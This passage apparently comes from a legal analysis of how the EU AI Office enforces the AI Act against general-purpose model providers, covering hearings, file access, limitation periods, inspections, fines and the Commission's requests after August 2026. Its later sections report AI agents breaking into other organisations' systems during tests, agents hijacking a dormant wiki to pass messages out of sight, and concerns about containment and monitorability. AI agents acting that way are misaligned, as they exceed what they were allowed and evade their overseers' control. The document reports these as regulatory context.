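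BSA objected that the provider can defend itself only in writing. In competition cases, a company can request an oral hearing, and an independent hearing officer settles disputes about procedure. BSA argued that written submissions may not be enough for disputes about a model's architecture, training or risks. The Commission added neither an oral hearing nor a hearing officer.

The Commission can answer that the right to be heard does not generally include a right to speak in person, and that it may still invite the provider to a meeting. This answer is reasonable on oral hearings but less convincing on the lack of a hearing officer, because a provider that wants more time or more documents has to ask the institution investigating it. An independent official could resolve such disputes within days, whereas a lawsuit could take years.

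#### Access to the file

A provider can request access to the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted.

The provider's outside advisers can see much more. In principle, the Commission gives them access to all documents on its file without redactions, on terms it sets in a decision. The provider must name a limited number of external lawyers, economists and technical experts in advance. These advisers may not be employees of the provider or tell it what the documents contain. The Commission can send them the documents electronically or require them to read some or all of the documents at its premises.

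If one of these advisers goes to work for the provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, both the adviser and the provider must promptly inform the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have the documents. The rules allow such a move, but they could make some experts hesitate in a field where people often change employers.

Separating the provider from its advisers could cause difficulties in technical cases. Suppose evaluators claim that a model explained how to disable a power grid, and the Commission redacts their prompts so that it can reuse the test. The outside expert can read the prompts but cannot show them to the engineers who know why the model responded as it did. The advisers have one week after getting access to ask the Commission to release a non-confidential version to the provider or to admit more outside experts.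 The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases where the provider could not otherwise defend itself properly.

Even outside advisers have no right to see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. This exclusion may cover a qualified alert that started the case, although the Commission may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold other documents if disclosure would harm the company that supplied them more than it would help the defence. It may give access to redacted documents instead of the full file to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative work.

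CCIA Europe considered the draft's access rules too broad. It feared that source code and trade secrets could leak, and wanted to limit access to people who needed to know. But the company seeking access is the one that may be fined. A large AI company may want generous access when it is the accused, but strict limits when another company's file contains its secrets. Using outside advisers is a sensible compromise, though it depends on those advisers keeping the secrets.

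#### Business secrets

The Commission may ask anyone who supplied a document to mark the business secrets in it, justify each claim, and provide a redacted version with a short description of what was removed. If they do not, the Commission may treat the document as non-confidential. A provider therefore has reason to mark its secrets carefully when it answers an information request, even if no proceedings are under way.

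If the Commission disagrees that information is confidential, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must inform the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still order disclosure by a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

CCIA Europe considered one week too short when many documents are in dispute, and asked for extensions. The final regulation keeps the one-week deadline. Its general rule on extensions probably does not help, because it covers deadlines set by the Commission, and this one is set by the regulation itself. A company can prevent automatic disclosure by sending a short objection in time, then use the second week to ask the EU courts for an urgent order.

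Uuk feared that providers would retaliate against complainants and proposed keeping a complainant's identity confidential unless the Commission gave reasons for disclosing it. The final regulation has no such rule, but it protects "other confidential information", which could include a complainant's name. A firm that fears retaliation should ask for this protection in its complaint, though the provider's outside advisers might still see its name.

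### Limitation periods

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues or recurs, from the day it stops. Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five years. The procedural regulation's examples are a request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. Restarts can extend the period to at most ten years, not counting time spent in court.

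The table follows a hypothetical provider that put one of the most advanced models on the EU market on 4 August 2026 without adversarial testing and withdrew it on 14 August. The provider receives one of the AI Office's first requests for information, which Mätzler dates to 24 August 2026, and the request covers this testing. The later events are invented, and the dates ignore the rules on weekends and holidays.

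| Date | Event | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | The provider withdraws the model, ending the conduct | 14 August 2031 |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office requests information | 24 August 2031 |
| 3 March 2031 | The AI Office invites the provider to a structured dialogue | 3 March 2036 |
| 6 February 2034 | The Commission opens proceedings | 14 August 2036 |

The last step would have extended the period to February 2039, but the ten-year maximum prevents this.

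The period also stops running while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts. If the Commission fined the provider in January 2036 and the provider sued on 14 March, five months of the ten years would remain. If the courts annulled the fine exactly three years later because of a procedural error, the Commission would have until 14 August 2039 to adopt a new decision.

CCIA Europe wanted investigative steps to pause the five-year period instead of restarting it. It also asked for a complete list of those steps and an absolute limit of ten years. Uuk defended the draft, pointing out that the period matches EU competition law and the EU's two main laws on digital platforms. He added that restarts give the Commission time for complex investigations. The Commission kept its approach, and its October 2026 draft for AI systems has the same ten-year maximum, according to Rijo.

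Extending the limitation period for time spent in court is easy to justify, since a provider could otherwise escape a fine by litigating until the period ran out. The open-ended list of steps that restart the period is harder to defend. A brief letter with one question, sent near the end of the five years, could add another five, and after nearly a decade many of the engineers who trained the model would have left.

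Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. That period restarts whenever the Commission, or a Member State acting at its request, takes steps to enforce payment. It stops running while the provider has been given time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement. The regulation sets no maximum on the total time for collection.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the General Court within two months and ten days of receiving the decision. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The provider cannot normally challenge the preliminary findings separately, because they only prepare the final decision.

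When the courts review legality, they check whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure, established the facts and interpreted the law correctly. They usually leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical judgements, but still check that the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the Commission's conclusions. They can annul a decision that fails this review, but they cannot replace it with their own request for safeguards.

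For fines, Article 101(5) goes further by giving the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction", which allows it to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU courts rarely increase fines. Suppose the Commission fines a provider €200 million for refusing access to a model and for having no copyright policy. If the judges find that the provider did have a policy, they can set a new amount for the refusal alone without returning the case to the Commission.

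This power makes up for some weaknesses in the Commission's procedure. The Commission investigates, brings charges and sets the fine, but independent judges can reconsider the amount, and the provider can argue its case before them in person. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the fine, although in competition cases the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee until the courts have ruled.

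## The wider powers over AI products built by the same company

Most people use general-purpose models only through chatbots or other AI systems built on them. The Omnibus gave the AI Office a second set of powers over many of these systems, so a company that makes both a model and a chatbot can face two different procedures at the same office.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The new Article 75(1), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gives the AI Office sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. The rule also applies if the two developers belong to the same undertaking (roughly, the same business group). The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever built the underlying model. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services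 Act, the EU's law on online platforms, once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The 2024 wording, reprinted on a reference page titled *Article 75*, already let the Office supervise systems built on a model from the same provider, but did not exclude national authorities. Recital 31 of the Omnibus, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, justifies the change by citing the Commission's existing exclusive power over models and the reach of the systems linked to them.

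National authorities keep some systems even when one company built everything:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity networks;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, in so far as Article 74(6) covers them;
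- systems used in the administration of justice.

The exception for banks is narrow because it covers only systems that a bank provides. Few banks train a general-purpose model, and a bank that builds on another company's model is already outside this part of Article 75. If a model developer sells banks its own credit-scoring tool, the AI Office supervises the developer, while national authorities supervise the banks that use the tool. The reference to Article 74(6) is also a poor match, since that provision covers only financial institutions, not the police.

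The term "undertaking" will probably cause more disputes. The Act does not define it, although the Czech Republic and Italy had asked for clarification, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). A wholly owned subsidiary clearly belongs to its parent's undertaking, but a company with a 30% stake in a model developer is probably not part of the developer's undertaking. A national authority would therefore normally supervise that company's chatbot, unless the chatbot were part of a very large platform.

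The new powers became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026). Until the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, the AI Office can use these powers mostly to enforce the bans on prohibited practices and the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have also covered certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

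### What the AI Office can do to a system's maker

Suppose a company in San Francisco sells a chatbot built on its own model and has a sales office in Dublin. The AI Office suspects that the chatbot does not tell users it is a machine.

The Office can start with a simple request for information. Under Article 75a(3), it must state in the request that the company does not have to answer, but that any answer must be correct and not misleading. If the company does not answer, the Office can demand the information by decision, which the company must obey but can challenge in the EU courts. The rules for general-purpose AI models do not separate simple requests from binding decisions in this way, which is why lawyers disagree about whether an Article 91 request is binding.

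The Office can order the company to give it access to the chatbot and explain how it works. It can also order the company to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This is useful early in a case because companies routinely delete chat logs and old versions of their software.

#### Inspections

Article 75a(4) allows remote and on-site inspections. Officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help and can call in the police.

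Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach. But the judge cannot demand documents from the case file or review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on the legality of the Office's decision.

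Officials could therefore search the Dublin office but not the San Francisco headquarters, where the engineers work. They may examine materials "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", so they may be able to examine files that Dublin staff can open, even if the server is in California. The company would surely contest this, and Article 75a does not expressly settle the question. A remote inspection might reach more material, but European police could not enforce it in San Francisco.

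#### Powers borrowed from product safety law

The Office also has the powers that Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation gives national inspectors. These include acquiring product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineering them. For a chatbot, this could mean opening an account in an invented customer's name, so that the company does not know it is dealing with a regulator. When the Office evaluates a model under Article 92, by contrast, it has to ask the provider for access and may then have to make the provider switch off its logs.

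Article 14(4) allows an authority to have internet companies restrict access to a website if nothing else would remove a serious risk. The Office could therefore block access to a dangerous chatbot whose maker ignored a withdrawal order, at least where people use it through a website. Article 93 gives the Office no such power over models.

Under Recital 33, the Office may not use a related general power to avoid the conditions in the new articles. It could not, for instance, call an information request a general market surveillance measure to leave out the warnings that Article 75a requires. The recital expressly allows it to use general powers that the new articles do not regulate, including orders to withdraw or recall a product.

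#### Fines, daily penalties and costs

Before it decides that a company has broken the rules, the Office must send preliminary findings that explain the measures it is considering. Its decision can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and impose a fine. The maximum depends on the breach:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice;
- €15 million or 3% for other breaches, including disobeying the Office's decisions;
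- €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request.

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The somewhat larger "small mid-caps" also get the lower figure, except when the fine is for a prohibited practice. Article 101 has neither this relief for smaller companies nor a lower maximum for misleading answers.

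Periodic penalty payments are the bigger difference. For each day of delay, they can reach 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. "Average daily" almost certainly applies to turnover as well as income, because the payments must be proportionate and a literal reading might allow 5% of a year's turnover every day. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion would then pay at most about €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the total would reach €600 million, the maximum fine for an ordinary breach, after 219 days.

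The Office can use these payments to enforce a binding information request, an inspection, a corrective measure or a commitment, but not to make a company answer a simple request. If a company does not comply, the Office may also recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical resources.

### The two sets of powers compared

| | Models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | AI systems (Articles 75a to 75d) |
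|---|---|---|
| Information | A request, which the provider probably has to answer | A simple request, which needs no answer, or a binding decision |
| Access | Access to the model for an evaluation, including source code | An order to give access to the system and explain it |
| Inspection | No power to enter premises | Remote inspections, and on-site inspections in the EU |
| Commitments | Only to reduce a systemic risk | To comply with any relevant provision |
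| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; no usable daily penalties | Up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, plus daily penalties |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with the parties' names and any penalties |

The powers over models are better on technical access. Article 92 and the procedural regulation describe this access in detail, including access to weights and system state, whereas Article 75a refers only to "access" and "explanations". Article 74(13) lets authorities request source code for high-risk systems, but only after other ways of checking have failed or proved insufficient.

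Publication could matter a great deal to companies. The publication duty in Article 75d(4) covers every decision under Articles 75b and 75c. As worded, this includes a decision to close a case because the Office found no breach. By contrast, the Act does not require the Commission to announce a fine on a model provider, although it would probably want to.

### Using evidence about a product against the model's provider

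Suppose inspectors in Dublin are looking for documents about the chatbot's missing notice and find an email. It says that the company skipped adversarial testing of the underlying model, which would breach Article 55. It is unclear at first sight whether the AI Office can use the email, because the Office has no power to search premises in a case about a model.

Article 75a(8), as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, limits the Office's use of information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including the duties on model providers. It doesn't restrict which companies the Office can use the information against, so it should make no difference if one subsidiary provides the chatbot and another the model.

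The company's best reply would be that the inspection power exists only for supervising systems. The Office must tell the company the subject matter and purpose of an inspection, and a search for model documents would go beyond a stated inquiry into chatbot notices. The company could also cite recital 33, which concerns how the new powers relate to general market surveillance powers. A court might extend the recital's reasoning to this case if the Office used a chatbot inspection to get around the limits of Articles 91 and 92.

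EU competition law offers a sensible middle course. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use documents from an inspection for purposes other than the stated one, but may open a new inquiry to check information it found by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court annulled later inspections because the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate suspicion, so the discovery was not accidental.

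If the courts follow these cases, the Office could treat the email as a lead and send the provider an Article 91 request for its testing records, which would then be evidence in the model case. The Office could not use a missing notice as a pretext to send inspectors to Dublin for those records. A company that answers a simple request about a chatbot should also consider that its voluntary answer may raise questions about the model.

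According to recital 32, authorities may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. No such condition applies between the AI Act's rules on systems and its rules on models, which supports the view that evidence gathered under one set of rules can be used to enforce the other. Under the same recital, the AI Office and the authorities enforcing the Digital Services Act should coordinate and take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

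### How the Council and Parliament shaped these powers

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have made the AI Office exclusively competent for these systems and left the Commission to define the Office's enforcement powers, including fines, later in an implementing act. The Netherlands objected that the power to impose penalties was an essential part of the law and belonged in the law itself. It proposed adding fines for systems to Article 101, alongside those for models.

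The Cypriot presidency of the Council instead wrote the powers into new articles. Its February draft made investigations optional, whereas an earlier version had required the Office to investigate when it had a reasonable suspicion, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The draft also introduced simple requests and inspections similar to those in competition law.

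Several governments disliked the result. In their comments to the Council of the EU:

- Austria argued that distinguishing simple requests from decisions would unduly limit the Office, and that binding commitments had no place in product safety law;
- Estonia doubted that exclusive powers respected national competences, and wanted to confine them to cross-border cases;
- Germany wondered whether all the new provisions were needed in the Act itself;
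- Ireland urged caution until there had been time to assess the division of powers under the Digital Services Act.

Ireland also wanted the AI Office to act on AI in large platforms only if the platform's home country had not done so. This would have given Ireland an important role, since many large platforms have their European headquarters there. Parliament wanted a weaker version that let the home country act if the Commission had not opened proceedings. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating table dated 8 May, shows that Parliament also wanted the Office's powers to be non-exclusive. The final text adopted neither idea and largely follows the Council on exclusivity and exceptions.

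According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the Council adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May.

Some of the smaller changes made the Office stronger. Unlike the February draft, the final text includes the power to seal premises and the duty to publish decisions. It also allows daily penalties for ignoring corrective measures, which Austria had pointed out were missing from the draft. Spain had worried that the Commission would both certify high-risk systems before their release and police them afterwards. The Commission must now delegate the tests to independent certification bodies, although these still act on its behalf.

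The February draft barred the Office from demanding material protected by legal professional privilege or journalistic privilege, but Articles 75a to 75d contain no such safeguard. The omission may matter little, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights still binds the Office and EU courts already protect communications with independent lawyers. An explicit rule would still have helped inspectors decide which documents to examine.

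### Why the model rules stayed as they were

The Omnibus's recitals do not explain why the legislature gave the Office the power to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties for chatbots but not for models. The most likely reason is that nobody had set out to revise the model rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the Omnibus as "further centralisation", which was not possible for models because the AI Office already had sole authority over them. Even the Dutch proposal to rewrite Article 101 kept the four grounds for fining model providers unchanged.

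Legislators were also under intense pressure to finish before 2 August, when the original high-risk rules would have started to apply, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Reopening Articles 91 to 93 would have meant another dispute, over powers the Commission had not yet used. Inside Privacy also wrote that Parliament and the Council were limiting the Office's exclusive competence over models, but the exceptions they proposed concerned AI systems.

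The Office can search a company's premises in Dublin because its chatbot lacks a required notice, but not because the company skipped safety tests on one of the world's most capable models. This difference is hard to defend, but the Commission cannot correct it through an implementing regulation because only the legislature can grant a power of search.

The Omnibus made one change to the codes of practice for models. The Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to Recital 41, the reason is that the codes have limited legal effect.

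The new tasks also compete with model supervision for staff. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030. Parliament wanted the Act to require enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but that wording ended up in a non-binding recital.

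## What the Commission has done since August 2026

In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission's only publicly known use of its powers over general-purpose models was to ask companies for information. By 6 December 2026, it had not announced any evaluations, corrective measures, binding commitments, formal proceedings or fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected them to start in December or January.

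Not all of the record comes from the Commission itself, so the table shows who made each event public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | The Commission announces the start of enforcement | The Commission |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests | A lawyer whose firm represents providers |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms requests to more than 30 companies | The Commission |
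| 7 September | The Commission confirms that it has an incident report from OpenAI | A spokesperson |
| 11 September | The Commission mentions the possibility of recalling models | A spokesperson |
| 9 October | News reports name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests | The responsible commissioner, in an interview |
| November | The Commission asks both companies for more details | A spokesperson |
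| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing proceedings | Unnamed sources |

### The first round of requests

The press release of 30 July (IP/26/1714) named no company as a target. The version that the European Commission reposted on 3 August mentioned risks that had "recently drawn public attention", including AI acting outside human control. This clearly referred to incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 31 July, officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the incidents before going public, and that they would see whether to follow up more formally, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

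The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The same day, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The announcement on 1 September, which AFP covered, gave the same number and almost certainly confirmed the August round rather than a second one. Because the news came out in stages, some later articles give the impression that the requests began in September.

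Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Agence Europe that the round had two strands, one on safety and security, especially of the most advanced models, and the other on copyright and transparency (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

It is less clear how many companies received which questions. Euractiv wrote that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and described the safety questions separately. AFP gave the same figure for the whole round. Mätzler describes a request to providers in general, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, so both reports may be right. If so, only a minority of the 30 or so companies had to answer the safety questions in full.

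#### What the AI Office asked

No complete letter is public. Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv gives the best official description of the safety questions, which covered:

- cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure, including how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access companies give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
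- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in a speech that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. That question is central to the summer's incidents, but she described it as part of the first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The AI Office therefore seems to have treated containment as a problem for the whole industry as well as for the two companies in the news.

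A well-run company should have most of these answers on file, since Article 55 already requires it to assess risks and protect its models. The question about outside recommendations may take more work, because a company could easily have a detailed report on its own tests but no record of why it ignored an independent researcher's warning.

Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Every provider must publish a summary, but Euractiv had previously reported that many had given only cursory information or none. Outsiders will be able to see whether more companies publish one over the coming months, but it will be harder to tell whether the Commission's letters were the reason.

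Mätzler concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have used the first year to prepare. In his view, they should by now have:

- checked whether their models count as general-purpose models and whether these carry systemic risk;
- written the necessary documentation;
- appointed a representative;
- signed the code of practice, or complied with its three chapters in another way.

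He found the Office's approach before August "very cooperative". His firm has a commercial interest in companies taking such letters seriously, but he is one of the few people outside the Commission to have described the letters from the recipients' side, and his list matches the duties in the Act.

Some recipients may have had good reason to answer that the transitional period until August 2027 still covered their models. Nobody has reported how many companies made this argument or whether the AI Office accepted it.

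#### Why some providers did not get a letter

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Agence Europe reported that most went to firms not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen.

This fits the Office's promise to try dialogue first. WSGR Data Advisor expected the Office to use its formal powers where dialogue did not resolve its concerns. Many companies were not already in dialogue with the Office, so it began with a formal request.

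A letter in August was therefore a poor indicator of how dangerous a company's models were. A small developer might get one for ignoring two emails about copyright, while a company with a far more capable model might not, because its staff spoke to the AI Office every week. The AI Office has no power to inspect a company's premises in a case about a model, although the headline of *More than 30 AI companies were covered* describes the requests as the Commission's "first inspections".

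### OpenAI and Anthropic

Reports conflict on when OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had contacted them. In mid-September, the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, but said it was in close contact with both.

Virkkunen confirmed in an interview with the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from several Chinese firms. *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported this on 9 October. A longer version, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), mentions the earlier requests to more than 30 unnamed companies in the next paragraph, so a reader could easily assume that OpenAI and Anthropic had been among them.

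They probably received their requests later. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the companies first handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests after judging the documents insufficient. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, which would mean they were sent between 1 and 9 October. An October date would also explain why the Commission said in September that it was in close contact with the two companies and mentioned no formal step.

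One or both may also have received the general questionnaire in August. Virkkunen said at the time that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received requests, without naming them.

The Commission was "investigating" the two companies only in the ordinary sense of the word. They were answering information requests, as were dozens of others, but the Commission had not opened the proceedings that can lead to a fine.

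#### The follow-up in November

By late November, the Commission had asked both companies new questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an article by the news outlet Rapporteur in which a Commission spokesperson described them. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

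These questions are much more specific than the ones Virkkunen described in August. Answers to the first two would give the Commission facts it would need for a case. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that the Commission wanted to learn whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. The question about changes since the incidents could help the companies, because a provider that has fixed a problem has a better argument against further measures and possibly for a lower fine.

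The last question has little to do with identifying the intruders or their targets, so the AI Office also seems to be using the exchange to learn about a general technical problem. A formal request may cover that problem only if the information is necessary to assess compliance. This should not be hard to show, since a provider that cannot monitor its model will have trouble assessing the risks.

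It is unclear whether the November questions were a new formal request or a follow-up within the existing one. A new request would restart the time limit on fines.

#### An incident report with no public date

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission without waiting for a request. On 7 September, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant wiki to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He said these reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

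Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed the report. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring and Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". Cornelißen, citing The Next Web, adds that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The report may still have been on time, because OpenAI could have told the Commission confidentially long before it told the public, as both companies did with the incidents they disclosed in July. The Commission knows when it received the report, and if the report was late, it can document a possible breach with two dates.

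### The warning about recalls

At the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. He also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just a set of rules on paper.

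Cornelißen's headline calls this a threat to recall models. He notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, which makes the statement politically significant. Legally, Regnier only listed what Article 93 allows. He did not announce a step against any company, and the Commission was far from able to justify one. It would have had to explain why a milder measure was not enough, while it was still relying on OpenAI and Anthropic for information about what had happened. The Commission also declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, which it would have to establish before withdrawing any of them.

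"Fully enforced" was also an overstatement. The AI Office's powers were fully in force, but the Office had used them only to send letters, and providers of many older models still had almost a year to comply.

Virkkunen made a similar point in her interview with dpa. She said that companies' warnings about their own systems' dangers might be marketing, but that a company that really considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She considered cybersecurity the main current risk and was more worried about biological weapons in the future. Her remarks help explain why security dominated the first safety questions. But a provider cannot learn from them how much risk the Commission will accept, which it would need to know before a release.

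### No public case so far

Responding to the Bloomberg report about proceedings, a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the clearest official statement of where the two cases stood in early December. It doesn't contradict Bloomberg, because officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. But Bloomberg's account of the plan relies on unnamed sources, and the plan could slip by a month or change.

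Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but the AI Office does not need them to keep investigating, evaluate a model or request changes. The companies could argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because they happened during testing.

No evaluation of a model under Article 92 is publicly known either. The closest equivalent is testing by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Cornelißen, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos before the Office's powers took effect, so its tests are little evidence of how the Office would use its own right of access. IAPP reported that in the months before August, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos, Regnier promised that the Commission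 would make sure it received access "if needed" once it had the power.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, so the Board's meetings might indicate whether one is planned. Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting covers a review of technological developments, regulatory sandboxes and several other subjects, but no planned evaluation. This is weak evidence that none is planned, since the Office could consult the Board in writing or keep the discussion confidential. The next meeting is due in early March.

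Silence from the Commission is generally hard to interpret, because the Commission does not have to announce that it has opened proceedings against a model provider and would not normally publish a company's answers. A provider may already have promised changes during a dialogue without making a formal commitment. On 16 November, the AI Office updated the Act's advisory forum, which represents industry, civil society and researchers, on its enforcement work, so the forum's members may know more than the public.

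Four months is also too short to judge how strict the Office is. Nobody outside it knows how many of the companies replied on time, or whether it treated signatories of the code of practice more gently than others. The two companies the public knows most about had already disclosed incidents that made headlines, so they are unlikely to be typical. If the Office has found a serious problem at a company that has kept quiet, outsiders would probably learn of it only from a leak or a formal decision.

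### Staff, advisers and contractors

The AI Office had about 140 staff before its powers took effect, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament, who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The question followed revelations about what Anthropic's Mythos could do.

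Forty people is not many to read answers from some of the world's largest technology companies, follow up on incidents, and prepare for evaluations that the Office has never carried out under Article 92. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030. The figures may not be directly comparable, because staff outside the safety unit can also work on models, for instance on copyright. But even if 20 or 30 of them do, the Office is well short of that recommendation.

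In her reply, Virkkunen noted that ENISA supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs, including its cybersecurity unit. She also said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. This means a company could not refuse, but it leaves open who would examine the model once the company grants access.

In November, critics focused on that second problem in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The letter came from Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with every step the law provides, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare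 about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

The criticism is fair for the first four months. The AI Office asked companies how they protect and monitor their models, and the companies answered. A provider can be fined for a misleading answer, but that gives it a reason to be careful only if the Office might notice. The call to use every step is less convincing as a general rule, because there is no need for a fine or a recall if a company fixes the problem after a letter. Better ways to verify what companies say would be useful either way, because the Office also needs them to decide when it can stop.

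The AI Office has begun to bring in outside help. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, whose tasks include supporting model testing and evaluation. The scientific panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, had met for the first time by early August. No qualified alert from the panel is publicly known. Such an alert would be the most natural trigger for an evaluation, so the panel may have more influence than its advisory role suggests.

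The Office also wants to buy expertise. In its answers on AI agents, the European Commission mentions a call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, with a separate lot for evaluating the safety and security of agents. That priority is sensible after this summer. But a contractor that builds tests for the Office would still have to pass the independence check before evaluating a company's model on the Office's behalf, so the Office may have more trouble finding evaluators than buying tests.

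Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps with little effort from the Commission. An employee may already know that a company's answer omits an incident, while forty officials in Brussels could spend months trying to find that out. The Commission has promised to keep reports made through its whistleblower tool confidential, so the public will rarely learn whether one prompted a request.

None of this replaces permanent staff. The Omnibus added a duty, now in Article 64(3) of the Act, to give the AI Office adequate resources. The duty sets no headcount, but the Office's supporters can cite it in the annual EU budget negotiations, where they will compete with others seeking more posts.

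## Whether the powers reach models still inside the laboratory

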